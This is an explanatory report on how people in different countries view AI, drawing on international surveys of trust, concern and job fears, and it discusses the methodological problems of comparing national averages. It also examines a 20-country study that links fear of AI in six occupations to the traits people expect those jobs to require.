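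This failure shows in the average answers, where the country that looks more favourable to AI depends on the item. On a scale from 1 to 10, Poles were more inclined than Britons to believe that AI would improve their lives (5.35 against 5.06), but less inclined to think they would use it in the future (5.83 against 6.19).

The item that loaded differently was "I think AI technology is positive for humanity". The other three concerned the respondent's own life, work and future use. Talik and colleagues suggest that personal and humanity-wide attitudes may be separate, which fits the distinction between user acceptance and societal acceptance. The World Values Survey's question closely resembles the humanity item, so it may have the same problem. The three countries compared were all Western and fairly rich, and the items probably don't work any better across Poland, Nigeria and Indonesia.

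*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a similar result for a scale of support for military AI in nine countries. Metric invariance held, but when the researchers treated support as a single attitude, scalar invariance failed, with fit dropping by 0.015. They could therefore compare what predicts support in each country more confidently than they could compare average support.

The most encouraging result concerns self-efficacy, here meaning people's confidence that they can learn to use AI. For *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, Oksanen, Osma and colleagues collected 20,173 responses in 12 countries, including Brazil, South Africa and Japan. The test across countries used 13,796 of these, and the rest came from additional surveys in Finland. Strict invariance failed, but scalar invariance passed narrowly. One measure of fit dropped by 0.009, and another was acceptable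 only under a more lenient limit than usual.

On this evidence, Oksanen and colleagues can compare national averages, which ranged from 19.3 in Japan to 28.7 in Brazil on a scale from 5 to 35. But all five items begin "I'm confident in my ability". If Brazilians agree more readily with any statement, their answers to all five will rise by about the same amount, and the test will treat this as greater confidence. Scalar invariance is good evidence that no single item is distorting the comparison. It is much weaker evidence against a habit that affects every item. (The Brazilian and South African samples also contained too many educated people, which no test of invariance can correct.)

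Only one of these tests concerned trust in a particular use of AI. *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas, 2025) surveyed 586 people in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia. Participants watched a short video about police facial recognition in China and London, then answered questions about having such a system in their own country. After dropping two items that worked badly, the researchers tested whether the remaining items combined in the same way in each pair of countries. The items did so in only three of the ten pairs: Singapore and Brazil, Singapore and Estonia, and Mongolia and Malaysia. The part of the scale that measures trust itself failed most often.

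People in the study may also have trusted the system for different reasons in different countries. In Brazil, Malaysia and Mongolia, trust was more closely related to the belief that the system would act in people's interests than to the belief that it was competent. In Singapore and Estonia, the reverse was true. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and age could explain them just as well as culture. People aged 18 to 24 made up 70 per cent of the Brazilian sample, 71 per cent of the Malaysian and 44 per cent of the Mongolian, compared with 12 per cent in Estonia and 2 per cent in Singapore. Beltrão and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and call their interpretations speculative.

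Many other studies validate a translated scale in one country at a time. *GAAIS-J* (Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito, 2025) tested a Japanese version of the General Attitudes scale on 3,689 people and removed one item that worked poorly. *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested a Chinese version of a different scale on 920 undergraduates, comparing men with women and one academic discipline with another. This work is necessary, but it shows only that a scale works within Japan or within China. A Japanese average of 3.5 could still mean something different from a British average of 3.5, especially if the two versions contain different items.

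### How much the rankings change

Failing a test of invariance doesn't show how wrong a ranking is. Researchers have a better idea of this from a survey that asked 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions how trustworthy scientists are. Its 12 questions covered four aspects of trustworthiness, including benevolence and openness. Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed the answers in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* and found that metric invariance held but scalar invariance failed.

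Yang and Ma then applied alignment, a statistical method that corrects for differences between countries in how the questions work. It gave acceptable results only for benevolence and openness, so they dropped the other two aspects. In the new ranking, 62 of the 68 countries changed position, typically by three places and in one case by 15. The overall order remained similar, with a correlation of 0.971 between the old and new rankings.

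Most of the movement came from the choice of questions rather than the correction for how countries answered them. Dropping two of the four aspects, without any alignment, also moved 62 countries, typically by three places. When Yang and Ma then aligned the remaining answers, 36 countries moved, typically by one place. In the original study, people with populist attitudes to science saw scientists as less trustworthy. This link was no longer significant in the aligned scores, and most of that change again came from using fewer questions.

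Researchers disagree about how serious a failed invariance test is. Yang and Ma describe a dispute in which Welzel and colleagues argued in 2023 that the problem is overstated and that comparisons can be valid even when equivalence is imperfect. Meuleman and colleagues replied that a lack of invariance can distort averages, rankings and correlations in ways that are hard to distinguish from real differences. Psychologists have since taken up the debate.

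A test of whether questions mean the same thing in two countries may fail even when everyone understood them, which supports the more relaxed view. On a scale that stops at 5, people in a very enthusiastic country will mostly choose answers near the top, so their answers vary less and are less closely related to one another. Defenders of national averages can also point out that these often match other facts about countries, such as income. That is weaker support than it seems, because if people in poorer countries are more inclined to agree with survey statements, a match between income and trust in AI could come from the same habit that the test was meant to detect.

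Larger gaps in trust are generally harder to explain by intercept differences alone. Under the assumptions of the invented example, an intercept difference of about half a point would be enough to produce the 18-point gap between emerging and advanced economies in the 47-country survey. Producing the 51-point gap between Nigeria and Japan would take a difference of about 1.4 points on a five-point scale, which is possible but would be a very large distortion. A difference in rank as small as 20th versus 23rd deserves little weight.

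### Remedies

Researchers can sometimes solve the problem by removing a bad item, as Talik and colleagues suggest doing with the one about humanity. Alignment is useful when there are many countries and many small differences. It lets the loadings and intercepts vary, and searches for the national averages that leave most items working almost alike everywhere and only a few working very differently. The method therefore depends on most of the items being sound. Suppose two countries score the same on three items about trust, but one scores half a point higher on a fourth. Alignment will tend to attribute the difference to the fourth item. If that country scores half a point higher on all four, alignment will estimate a higher level of trust there, even if its people merely agree more readily.

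Anchoring vignettes can detect a habit of giving higher or lower ratings on every question. Researchers describe an imaginary person and ask everyone to rate her on the same scale they use for themselves. For example, they might ask how much Maria trusts her clinic's screening system if she follows it when she has a cold but insists on seeing a nurse when she has chest pain. If people give Maria an average of 3.0 in Country A and 3.5 in Country B, they are using different numbers for the same behaviour. If they rate their own trust at 3.4 in Country A and 3.9 in Country B, both averages are 0.4 above Maria's, so the apparent difference in trust disappears.

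Vignettes work only if people in both countries picture Maria the same way and judge her by the standard they apply to themselves. Someone who has never seen a clinic with a nurse may find her behaviour puzzling. Vignettes also need translating and take up time in an interview that may already last an hour.

The simplest remedy is to rank tasks within each country and then compare the rankings across countries. Suppose people in Country A rate an AI teacher 3.4 and an AI doctor 2.9, while people in Country B rate them 3.9 and 3.4. People in Country B may be more accepting or may only use higher numbers, but both countries prefer the teacher by half a point. A habit of agreeing raises both ratings, so its effect on the gap largely cancels out. A preference for the ends of the scale may widen the gap but will not usually reverse the order. The finding that healthcare was the most trusted application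 in 42 of 47 countries is therefore more reliable than any single country's percentage.

Comparing tasks within each country does not correct a mistranslation that affects only one task, or a difference in wording such as "I would use" and "I would let". It also can't show which country is more willing to hand work over to AI. Two countries may rank the tasks in the same order even if most people in one would accept AI doing all of them and most people in the other would accept it doing none.

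## What the large surveys find, country by country

In 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, the World Risk Poll asked people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) analyses the 154,195 responses. The share expecting mostly harm was 49 per cent in Latin America, 47 per cent in North America, 25 per cent in South-East Asia and 11 per cent in East Asia.

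Pollsters have since asked more specific questions about trust, excitement, concern and jobs. North America is still among the regions most worried about AI in general, and South-East Asia is among the most hopeful. The ranking of regions on jobs depends on which question is asked.

### Trust, excitement and concern

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people between late 2024 and January 2025. They asked how willing people were to trust AI systems, for example by relying on their output or giving them information. In emerging economies, 57 per cent were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced economies. Half the people in emerging economies also thought that the benefits of AI outweighed its risks. In advanced economies, 38 per cent thought the benefits were greater, 37 per cent thought the risks were greater, and 25 per cent thought the two were balanced.

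Across all 47 countries, 68 per cent of people were optimistic about AI and 61 per cent were worried, so at least 29 per cent were both.

In its yearly AI Monitor, Ipsos asks people whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", and separately whether these products make them excited. In March and April 2025, it surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. According to Stanford HAI, 52 per cent said they were nervous and 53 per cent said they were excited. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half in either country were nervous. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, again reports almost equal excitement and nervousness. On average, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

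The Pew Research Center instead asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. For its 2025 report, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April, and 5,023 Americans in June. Poushter and colleagues found that in the median country, 34 per cent were mainly concerned, 42 per cent felt both equally and 16 per cent were mainly excited. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported that this share was lowest in South Korea, at 16 per cent, and India, at 19 per cent. Excitement was not the most common answer in any country.

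Pew repeated the question with more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Across the countries, a median of 37 per cent were mainly concerned and 41 per cent were equally concerned and excited. Lippert reports that concern about AI is especially widespread in high-income countries. General concern was highest in Australia (53 per cent), the United States and Brazil (both 52) and Canada (50), according to *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary of the results by the Russian news agency АПН.

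Gallup's results, published five days after Pew's, look much more positive. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. In 25 of the countries, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18, most expected it to be good for their country.

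The design of the questions could explain much of this difference. Unlike Pew, Gallup leaves out people who have never heard of AI. It also lets people report several feelings, while Pew offers a middle answer that around four in ten people choose. Someone who feels curious, pleased and a little worried about AI could easily count as positive in Gallup's survey and as "equally concerned and excited" in Pew's.

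The two organisations agree more closely on where people worry. Diego-Rosell notes that worry is also high in Western countries in the Gallup data. GZERO Media (2026) reported another poll in June, in which the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse.

### Exceptions to the regional pattern

Japan is the best-known exception, because so few of its people are willing to trust AI. But they don't seem to fear machines in general. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries for the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a collaboration between research institutions. They found that people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than people elsewhere with the idea of riding in a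 driverless car or having a robot operate on them.

South Koreans also had the lowest level of general concern in Pew's 2025 survey. In 2026, 21 per cent were mainly excited, more than were mainly concerned. South Korea is as rich as many of the European countries where concern is much more common, so high income does not always bring widespread concern.

Brazil is an exception in the opposite direction. It is an emerging economy in a region that Ipsos describes as more excited about AI than most, yet Pew found Brazilians as concerned as Americans. Survey methods may explain part of this, since Pew interviewed Brazilians in person in 2025, while Ipsos surveys people online. The 2019 poll, which also found Latin Americans pessimistic, did not depend on internet users either.

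In Africa, the results for Nigeria show how much apparent enthusiasm for AI depends on the survey. In Gillespie and colleagues' online panel, 79 per cent of Nigerians were willing to trust AI. Pew asked a different question in 2026, about mood, and only 25 per cent were mainly excited, though this was still more than were mainly concerned. Ghana's figure for excitement was similar, at 27 per cent.

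Nigeria is also a poor guide to the rest of the continent. Gillespie and colleagues name six emerging economies where trust, acceptance and use of AI are consistently high: China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. South Africa, which they also surveyed, is not on the list. In Kenya, only 12 per cent of adults told Pew in 2025 that they had heard or read a lot about AI, so opinion there may still be forming.

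The Middle East does not fit neatly into the division between rich and poor countries. Gillespie and colleagues follow the International Monetary Fund in counting Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as emerging economies, but both are rich. Pew uses the World Bank's income groups, which would place them with Germany and Japan. Israel, an advanced economy by any definition, has comparatively high trust and acceptance. In 2026, 29 per cent of Israelis were mainly excited, again more than were mainly concerned. Views in Israel differ widely by age. In 2025, 46 per cent of Israelis under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15 per cent of those aged 50 and over.

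News reports differ on how many countries have more people mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) names only Israel, whereas АПН lists Israel, Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh. TechSpot may have left out countries where the lead was within the margin of error. Bangladesh is hardly enthusiastic, since only 10 per cent of its people were mainly excited. Even fewer were mainly concerned, so the great majority either felt both equally or gave no opinion.

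### Expected job losses

In 2026, Pew also asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. In the median country, 46 per cent expected fewer jobs, 9 per cent expected more, 13 per cent expected little difference and 25 per cent were not sure.

People in rich countries were the most pessimistic. In both South Korea and Australia, 76 per cent expected fewer jobs, followed by the United States (71 per cent), Greece (68), and Canada and Britain (both 61). In Nigeria, 27 per cent expected more jobs and 26 per cent expected fewer. In Thailand and the Philippines, the most common answer was "not sure".

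In all 37 countries, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than expected it to narrow the gap. South Koreans were again the most pessimistic, with 54 per cent expecting a wider gap. Pakistan had the largest share expecting a narrower one, at 24 per cent.

South Koreans are among the least anxious people in the world about AI in general, but they are also the most likely to expect it to cause job losses. This makes it difficult to treat concern about AI as a single attitude. A Korean may well enjoy using AI and welcome more of it in daily life while thinking it will leave fewer jobs for her children.

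(The *AI Index Report 2026* appears to contradict Pew here. Its text states that more than 60 per cent of people in South Korea, Japan, India and several other countries expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. But the chart that accompanies this claim shows answers to a different question, about whether to put scientific progress or regulation first, so the claim deserves little weight.)

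The ISSP asked how worried people were that machines, computer programs and AI would "take over many of the jobs done by humans" in the next ten years. On average across the 29 countries, about 60 per cent were very or somewhat worried. Finland was near the bottom with 43 per cent and the Philippines near the top with 82 per cent. The United States was above average at 68 per cent. National teams collected the data at different times between late 2022 and early 2026, so some people answered when ChatGPT was new and others after it had been in use for years.

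Many Filipinos told Pew that they did not know whether AI would reduce the number of jobs, but few people anywhere in the world are more worried about it. Not knowing how likely a danger is can itself make people worry.

The way Filipinos use rating scales might also affect their results. On the ISSP's questions about driverless cars and robotic surgery, a low number meant discomfort. Filipinos were the most uncomfortable on both, so a habit of picking high numbers can't explain their answers. A preference for the ends of the scale could still exaggerate all three results.

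A spread of 39 points between Finland and the Philippines sounds enormous. Yet Bautista and colleagues calculate that only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in attitudes lies between countries, and the rest between people in the same country. Their model supposes that everyone has some underlying level of worry. Within each country, people vary around the national average with a fixed variance of about 3.29, which comes from the type of curve the model uses. The share of variation between countries is then

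variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + 3.29).

For this share to be 6 per cent, the variance between countries must be about 0.21. If 60 per cent of people are worried in a typical country, about 95 per cent of countries will then fall between 38 and 79 per cent, close to the range the ISSP found. National averages can therefore differ by 40 points even though a person's country is a poor guide to their opinion. For example, more than four in ten Finns are worried about jobs, and almost one in five Filipinos are not.

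### Fear for one's own job

The Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune reported in *AI job fears vary across regions* that concern about AI taking jobs was highest in South-East Asia and South Asia, and much lower in Western Europe. This appears to reverse Pew's pattern. The figures come from the End of Year Survey 2025 of the Gallup International Association, a network of pollsters unconnected with Gallup, the American company. The association's members interviewed 60,458 adults in 61 countries between October 2025 and January 2026, online in 37 countries, face to face in 13 and by telephone in 11.

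Thirty-six per cent of respondents were worried that AI could replace their own job, 46 per cent were not, and 14 per cent were outside the workforce. The association gives each country a net score, the percentage who are worried minus the percentage who are not. The Philippines had the highest score (+61), followed by India (+40), Indonesia (+36), Peru (+33) and Ecuador (+25). The lowest scores were in Estonia (−45), Sweden (−44), Norway (−43), Denmark (−42) and Kazakhstan (−40). Low-income economies averaged +7, middle-income economies 0 and high-income economies −20.

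Pew asked about AI in daily life and about jobs in the country as a whole, while the association asked about the respondent's own livelihood. These questions can easily produce opposite answers. A Danish accountant may expect AI to eliminate thousands of jobs in Denmark but not expect to lose hers, or not expect to suffer much if she does. A call-centre worker in Manila may like AI and use it every day but worry about how long her employer will need her.

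| Question | High results | Low results |
|---|---|---|
| Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited? (Poushter and colleagues, 2025) | About half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece | South Korea 16%, India 19% |
| Will AI mean fewer jobs in your country over 20 years? (Pew's 2026 survey, reported by TechSpot) | South Korea and Australia 76%, United States 71% | Nigeria 26% |
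| How worried are you that AI will take over many human jobs within ten years? (Bautista and colleagues) | Philippines 82% | Finland 43% |
| Are you worried that AI could replace your own job? (net score, The Express Tribune) | Philippines +61, India +40 | Estonia −45, Sweden −44 |

India's ranking changes most between the questions. It was almost the least concerned country in Pew's 2025 survey but the second most worried in the association's survey. Finland shows the opposite pattern, with Finns the least willing of 47 publics to trust AI but among the least worried about its effect on jobs.

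These surveys are hard to compare because the pollsters may have reached different kinds of people. Many of the Indians Pew interviewed in 2025 had never heard of AI, which may have lowered the share who were mainly concerned. Indian opinion may also have changed between the two surveys.

Stronger evidence comes from Pew's 2026 survey, which asked the same people both questions. Older people were still more likely than younger ones to be concerned about AI in daily life, but younger people were more likely to expect job losses, in countries as different as Canada, France, Sweden, Indonesia, India and Malaysia. Sampling differences between countries could not explain this reversal between age groups. It shows that a group can be less concerned about AI in general yet more likely to expect job losses, although Pew asked about jobs in the country, not the respondent's own.

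Education seems to have a similar effect. In many of the middle-income countries Pew surveyed, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect fewer jobs, largely because poorer and less educated people were more often unsure. In the association's survey, less educated people were more worried, with a net score of +1 against −14 for the more educated. This comparison combines people from all 61 countries, so the gap may arise partly because less educated respondents more often live in poor countries.

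Answers to other questions about people's own work suggest that a person can be both hopeful and afraid. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, people in Indonesia were relatively optimistic that AI would improve both their own jobs and the job market, yet Indonesia has the third-highest score for fear of replacement. People in Europe and North America had low expectations for the job market and somewhat better ones for their own jobs, which fits the accountant's view that AI will mostly hurt other people.

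The association's scores are easy to misread where many people have no job. The newspaper's summary was that only 13 per cent of Pakistanis were worried about AI replacing their work. But 52 per cent of the Pakistani respondents did no paid work and about 26 per cent could not or would not answer. Only 23 per cent expressed a view, with 13 per cent worried and 10 per cent not. Among those with a view, then, the share who were worried was

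13 ÷ (13 + 10) = 57 per cent.

The same calculation for the whole survey gives 36 ÷ (36 + 46) = 44 per cent, so Pakistani workers with an opinion look rather more worried than the world average, not far less. If the Pakistani sample was the usual 1,000 or so people, the 57 per cent figure is based on about 230 respondents and could be off by six points or more. Net scores generally move towards zero when many people are out of work, retired or undecided, which can hide much of the fear among people with jobs.

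Fear for one's own job doesn't simply fall as countries get richer, either. Kazakhstan is not an advanced economy, and West Asia was the least worried region the newspaper lists (−26, compared with −22 in Western Europe). Among rich countries, South Korea again stands out. In S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026), two-thirds of internet users in both South Korea and India agreed that AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in China and the United States. These figures can't be compared with the association's, because people can agree that something *might* happen without thinking it likely. But they suggest that South Koreans' pessimism about jobs extends to their own.

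### Changes over time

Few pollsters have asked the same question in the same countries for long. The two most useful series are Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and Ipsos's international averages. Pew published its results in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, and The Living Library reproduces them year by year.

| Year | Americans more concerned than excited (Pew) | Nervous about AI products, all countries (Ipsos) | See more benefits than drawbacks, all countries (Ipsos) |
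|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 39% | 52% |
| 2023 | 52% | 52% | 54% |
| 2024 | 51% | 50% | 55% |
| 2025 | 50% | 52% | 59% |
| 2026 | 52% | – | – |

Both measures of worry rose by 13 or 14 points between 2022 and 2023, and neither has changed much since. Ipsos attributes the rise to the arrival of ChatGPT and says that opinion has changed more slowly than the technology. Over the same years, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose slowly. Ipsos has changed the list of countries it surveys, which could explain changes of a point or two, but probably not the jump in worry.

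The share of Americans who were mainly excited about AI halved, from 18 per cent in 2021 to 9 per cent in 2026. The share who were equally excited and concerned also fell, from 45 to 37 per cent.

A stable international average can hide large changes in individual countries. In India, one of the countries most trusting of AI, nervousness about AI products rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country Ipsos surveyed, while excitement rose by only 2. In Germany and France, which have been more sceptical, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 and 10 points between 2022 and 2025. These gains were among the largest, but both countries remained less positive than much of Asia and Latin America.

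Pew's international median for general concern about AI was 34 per cent in 2025 and 37 per cent in 2026, but this does not show a trend because the 2026 figure covers more countries. Where concern has grown in recent years, young people account for much of the increase, most noticeably in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

The United States is the only country where Pew had asked its question about jobs before. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5 per cent, while the share expecting little difference fell from 14 to 10 per cent and the share who were not sure fell from 16 to 14 per cent.

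In its last comparison, Ipsos found no similar shift in people's expectations about their own jobs. In both 2024 and 2025, 11 per cent of respondents thought AI was very likely to replace their current job within five years, and 56 per cent thought it was not likely.

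## Fear of AI in six occupations: a model tested in 20 countries

People can fear AI in occupations other than their own. A patient may dread being treated by AI, even though she would lose no income if it replaced doctors. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each country about this kind of fear for six occupations: doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. To explain the differences they found, they tested the idea that people fear AI in a job when they think the job needs human qualities that AI could not have.

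The model draws on research into how people judge one another. Americans, for example, think that doctors and managers must both be competent, but that only doctors must also be warm. An AI system that seems clever but cold should therefore frighten them more as a doctor than as a manager. Predicting their fear requires knowing both what they think of AI and what they expect of the occupation.

### The survey and the match score

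The 20 countries were Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents came from an online panel, and each national sample matched the population in age and gender.

Respondents first rated how far a good doctor, judge and so on should be warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). They then watched a one-minute video that introduced AI through examples such as self-driving cars, Apple's voice assistant Siri and online advertisements. Next, they rated how far AI could have the same eight traits "at its full potential". Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI doing each job, again from 0 to 100.

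The match score is the number of traits, out of eight, for which a respondent's rating of AI is at least as high as the level she thinks the job requires. An invented respondent might give these ratings:

| Trait | A good doctor should be | A good journalist should be | AI could be | Match for doctor | Match for journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 80 | 30 | 35 | No | Yes |
| Sincere | 90 | 70 | 50 | No | No |
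| Tolerant | 75 | 60 | 60 | No | Yes |
| Fair | 85 | 75 | 80 | No | Yes |
| Competent | 95 | 85 | 90 | No | Yes |
| Determined | 70 | 90 | 85 | Yes | No |
| Intelligent | 90 | 80 | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| Imaginative | 40 | 50 | 55 | Yes | Yes |
| **Match score** | | | | **3** | **6** |

She should be less afraid of an AI journalist than of an AI doctor. Respondents rated AI only once, so her opinion of AI is the same in both cases, and the difference between her two scores comes entirely from what she expects of each job.

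The score doesn't measure how far AI falls short on a trait. AI falls 45 points short of the warmth she wants in a doctor and only 5 points short of the competence, but each counts as one missing trait. All eight traits also have equal weight, so imagination counts as much as competence, even for a doctor.

### Which jobs and countries

Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, above 64 points in each, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, below 53. The United States was the only Western country in either group. Germany was in between, according to *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace*, a summary by the Max Planck Society, the research organisation where the study's lead author works.

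The ranking of the jobs varied much less. People feared AI judges most or second-most in all 20 countries, and AI journalists least or second-least in 17. Like other rankings of tasks within countries, this one is more trustworthy than the ranking of countries.

People in different countries also generally agreed that care workers should be warm, judges fair, doctors sincere and journalists determined. But how much of each trait they wanted varied by country, and their opinions of AI's potential varied even more.

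Dong and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how afraid most other people in their country were. Most respondents seem to have started from their own fear and added a little. As a result, more than half of the guesses in each country were above the true average, ranging from 51 per cent in China to 64 per cent in Nigeria. In South Korea and the United Kingdom, the researchers offered half of the sample a reward for accurate guesses, but this did not noticeably improve accuracy.

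### Real and synthetic countries

Even if people in all 20 countries were equally afraid, the averages from samples of 500 people per country would differ slightly by chance. Dong and colleagues estimated the size of these differences with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from existing data.

The researchers pooled the answers about AI judges from all the countries and drew 500 at random, returning each answer to the pool before drawing the next. These 500 answers made up a synthetic country. They made 20 such countries, which differed only by chance, and calculated how much the countries' averages varied. They then did the same for the other jobs.

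The variance between the synthetic countries' averages ranged from 1.0 to 4.2, depending on the job. Between the real countries, it ranged from 13.2 to 37.1. Chance therefore accounts for only a small part of the differences between countries.

Variance is in squared points, so its square root gives a better sense of scale. A typical real country was about four to six points from the overall average, compared with one or two points for a synthetic country. These differences between the samples are real but modest on a 100-point scale.

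The bootstrap can't show that fear accounts for all the differences between countries, because response styles and unrepresentative panels can also make real countries differ more than synthetic ones. Dong and colleagues point out that other researchers can convert the published data into ranks to examine differences in how people use the scale.

### Does the match score predict fear?

Before collecting the data, Dong and colleagues publicly registered their main prediction, that people with a higher match score for a job would be less afraid of AI in that job. The results supported this, and fear was about one point lower for each additional matched trait. They calculated that the data were more than 10,000 times as likely if the link existed as if it did not.

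The link almost certainly exists, but it is very weak. Match scores explained only 0.4 per cent of the variance in individuals' fear. The invented respondent's scores of 3 and 6 predict that she will fear an AI journalist about three points less than an AI doctor, but her other reasons for liking or disliking AI could easily outweigh that difference.

The researchers then averaged the individual answers for each job in each country, reducing 60,000 pairs of numbers to 120. Match scores now explained 40 per cent of the variance.

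Averaging can produce this kind of jump without any change in how people think. Suppose that each matched trait reduces fear by exactly one point, and that match scores have a standard deviation of 2 among individuals. The match score then contributes a variance of 1² × 2² = 4. If everything else that affects people's fear, from their temperament to the films they have seen, contributes 996, the match score explains

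4 ÷ (4 + 996) = 0.4 per cent.

Now take averages of 500 people. Their personal differences mostly cancel out, and the variance from these falls to 996 ÷ 500, or about 2. If the average match scores have a standard deviation of 1, they contribute a variance of 1 and explain

1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 33 per cent.

The same weak influence looks strong in averages because averaging removes most of the variation between individuals that hid it, so a result about averages is a poor guide to individuals. If a hospital convinced a patient that AI could be sincere, the model would still predict only about one point less fear.

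However, averaging out personal differences is probably not the whole explanation. The variance of the real averages is far higher than 2, because people in a country share influences that do not cancel out. If the total variance were 13.2, the lowest figure for the real countries, the match score in the example would explain less than 8 per cent of it. For the match score to explain 40 per cent, fear would have to fall more steeply with rising match scores across the averages than it does across individuals. This could happen if the jobs with low match scores also frighten people for other reasons, such as a judge's power to send someone to prison.

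Dong and colleagues checked for this by allowing each occupation its own general level of fear. The match score then explained 15 per cent of the variance in the averages instead of 40, and its estimated effect fell by more than half. The link remained statistically significant, so match scores seem to matter even after accounting for differences between occupations that hold across countries. But much of the original 40 per cent came from those differences, and six occupations is a small number on which to base a general theory.

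The test on averages was also exploratory. The researchers had registered a plan to graph the averages for each country, but not to run this statistical test. When researchers choose a test after collecting their data, they have more freedom to settle on one that gives a striking result, so the 40 per cent figure needs confirmation in new data. The prediction about individuals, which they registered in advance, explained 0.4 per cent.

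Part of the model's success comes from the traits people required of a job, regardless of how well they thought AI matched them. Among the averages, these requirements alone explained 28.5 per cent of the variance in fear. People were more afraid of AI in jobs they expected more of. AI's perceived potential alone explained almost none of the variance.

That second result is surprising if the aim is to explain why some countries are more afraid than others. Opinions of AI's potential differed more between countries than fear did, yet the countries whose people thought more highly of AI were not generally less afraid of it. The statistical model also gives each country its own baseline level of fear. It is therefore better at explaining why people in one country fear AI judges more than AI journalists than at explaining why Indians are more afraid than the Japanese. (None of the economic and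 cultural indices that the researchers tried was significantly related to fear either.)

### China, Japan and Turkey

In 17 of the 20 countries, people were less afraid of AI in jobs with higher average match scores. The exceptions were China, Japan and Turkey. Dong and colleagues don't draw strong conclusions from these exceptions, because a model tested in 20 countries can be expected to fail in a few by chance. Each country has only six averages, one for each job, so one or two unusual jobs can reverse the result.

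The three exceptions are also the three countries where people were least afraid. If exceptions occurred at random, the probability of this would be 1 in 1,140. This suggests that low fear and the model's failure are connected, but the evidence is weaker than that figure implies, because a researcher who notices a pattern afterwards could have noticed many others.

Dong and colleagues suggest that people may stop caring whether AI has the right traits where they have little fear of it. But average fear in China, Japan and Turkey was not close to zero. If many respondents there often chose the middle of the scale, that would also produce averages near 50 and differences between jobs so small that chance could easily put the jobs in the wrong order. Researchers could check this in the published data.

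The model fits India, Nigeria, Brazil and Saudi Arabia as well as the Western countries, so it describes more than Western psychology. But the exceptions count against calling it universal. A company could not safely rely on it to predict which uses of AI would alarm people in China or Japan, two of the largest markets in the study.

### Why people fear AI judges so much

People feared AI judges considerably more than their match scores predicted. Dong and colleagues conclude that most of the concern about AI in court comes from something not included in their model.

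The Max Planck Society suggests that people worry about fairness, transparency and moral judgement. It also suggests that fear of AI journalists is low because readers can decide for themselves what to do with an article, whereas people have little choice about a court's ruling. The survey did not test these suggestions.

Fairness cannot easily explain the whole gap, because it was already one of the eight traits, but it may explain some of it. The match score gives fairness no more weight than warmth, so a respondent who thinks AI could have every trait a judge should have except fairness would have a match score of 7 out of 8. If she thinks an unfair judge is worse than no judge, she will be much more afraid than her score indicates.

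The eight traits did not include transparency. Later researchers expanded the list to twelve, adding traits such as being explainable and open to challenge. Both seem relevant to a defendant, who may want to know the reasons for a verdict and appeal against it. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used the longer list to ask 202 workers and 197 developers which traits they wanted in AI for 171 work tasks. But that survey measured what people wanted from AI at work, not what they feared, so it remains uncertain whether the extra traits would close the gap for judges.

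### Fear beside trust in India

India had one of the highest levels of fear in the study, but its people are also among the most trusting of AI. In the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 76 per cent of Indians were willing to trust AI systems and 90 per cent accepted or approved of their use. Yankouskaya and colleagues also found that people in India and Saudi Arabia were among the most willing to have AI as a doctor, teacher, mental-health adviser or companion.

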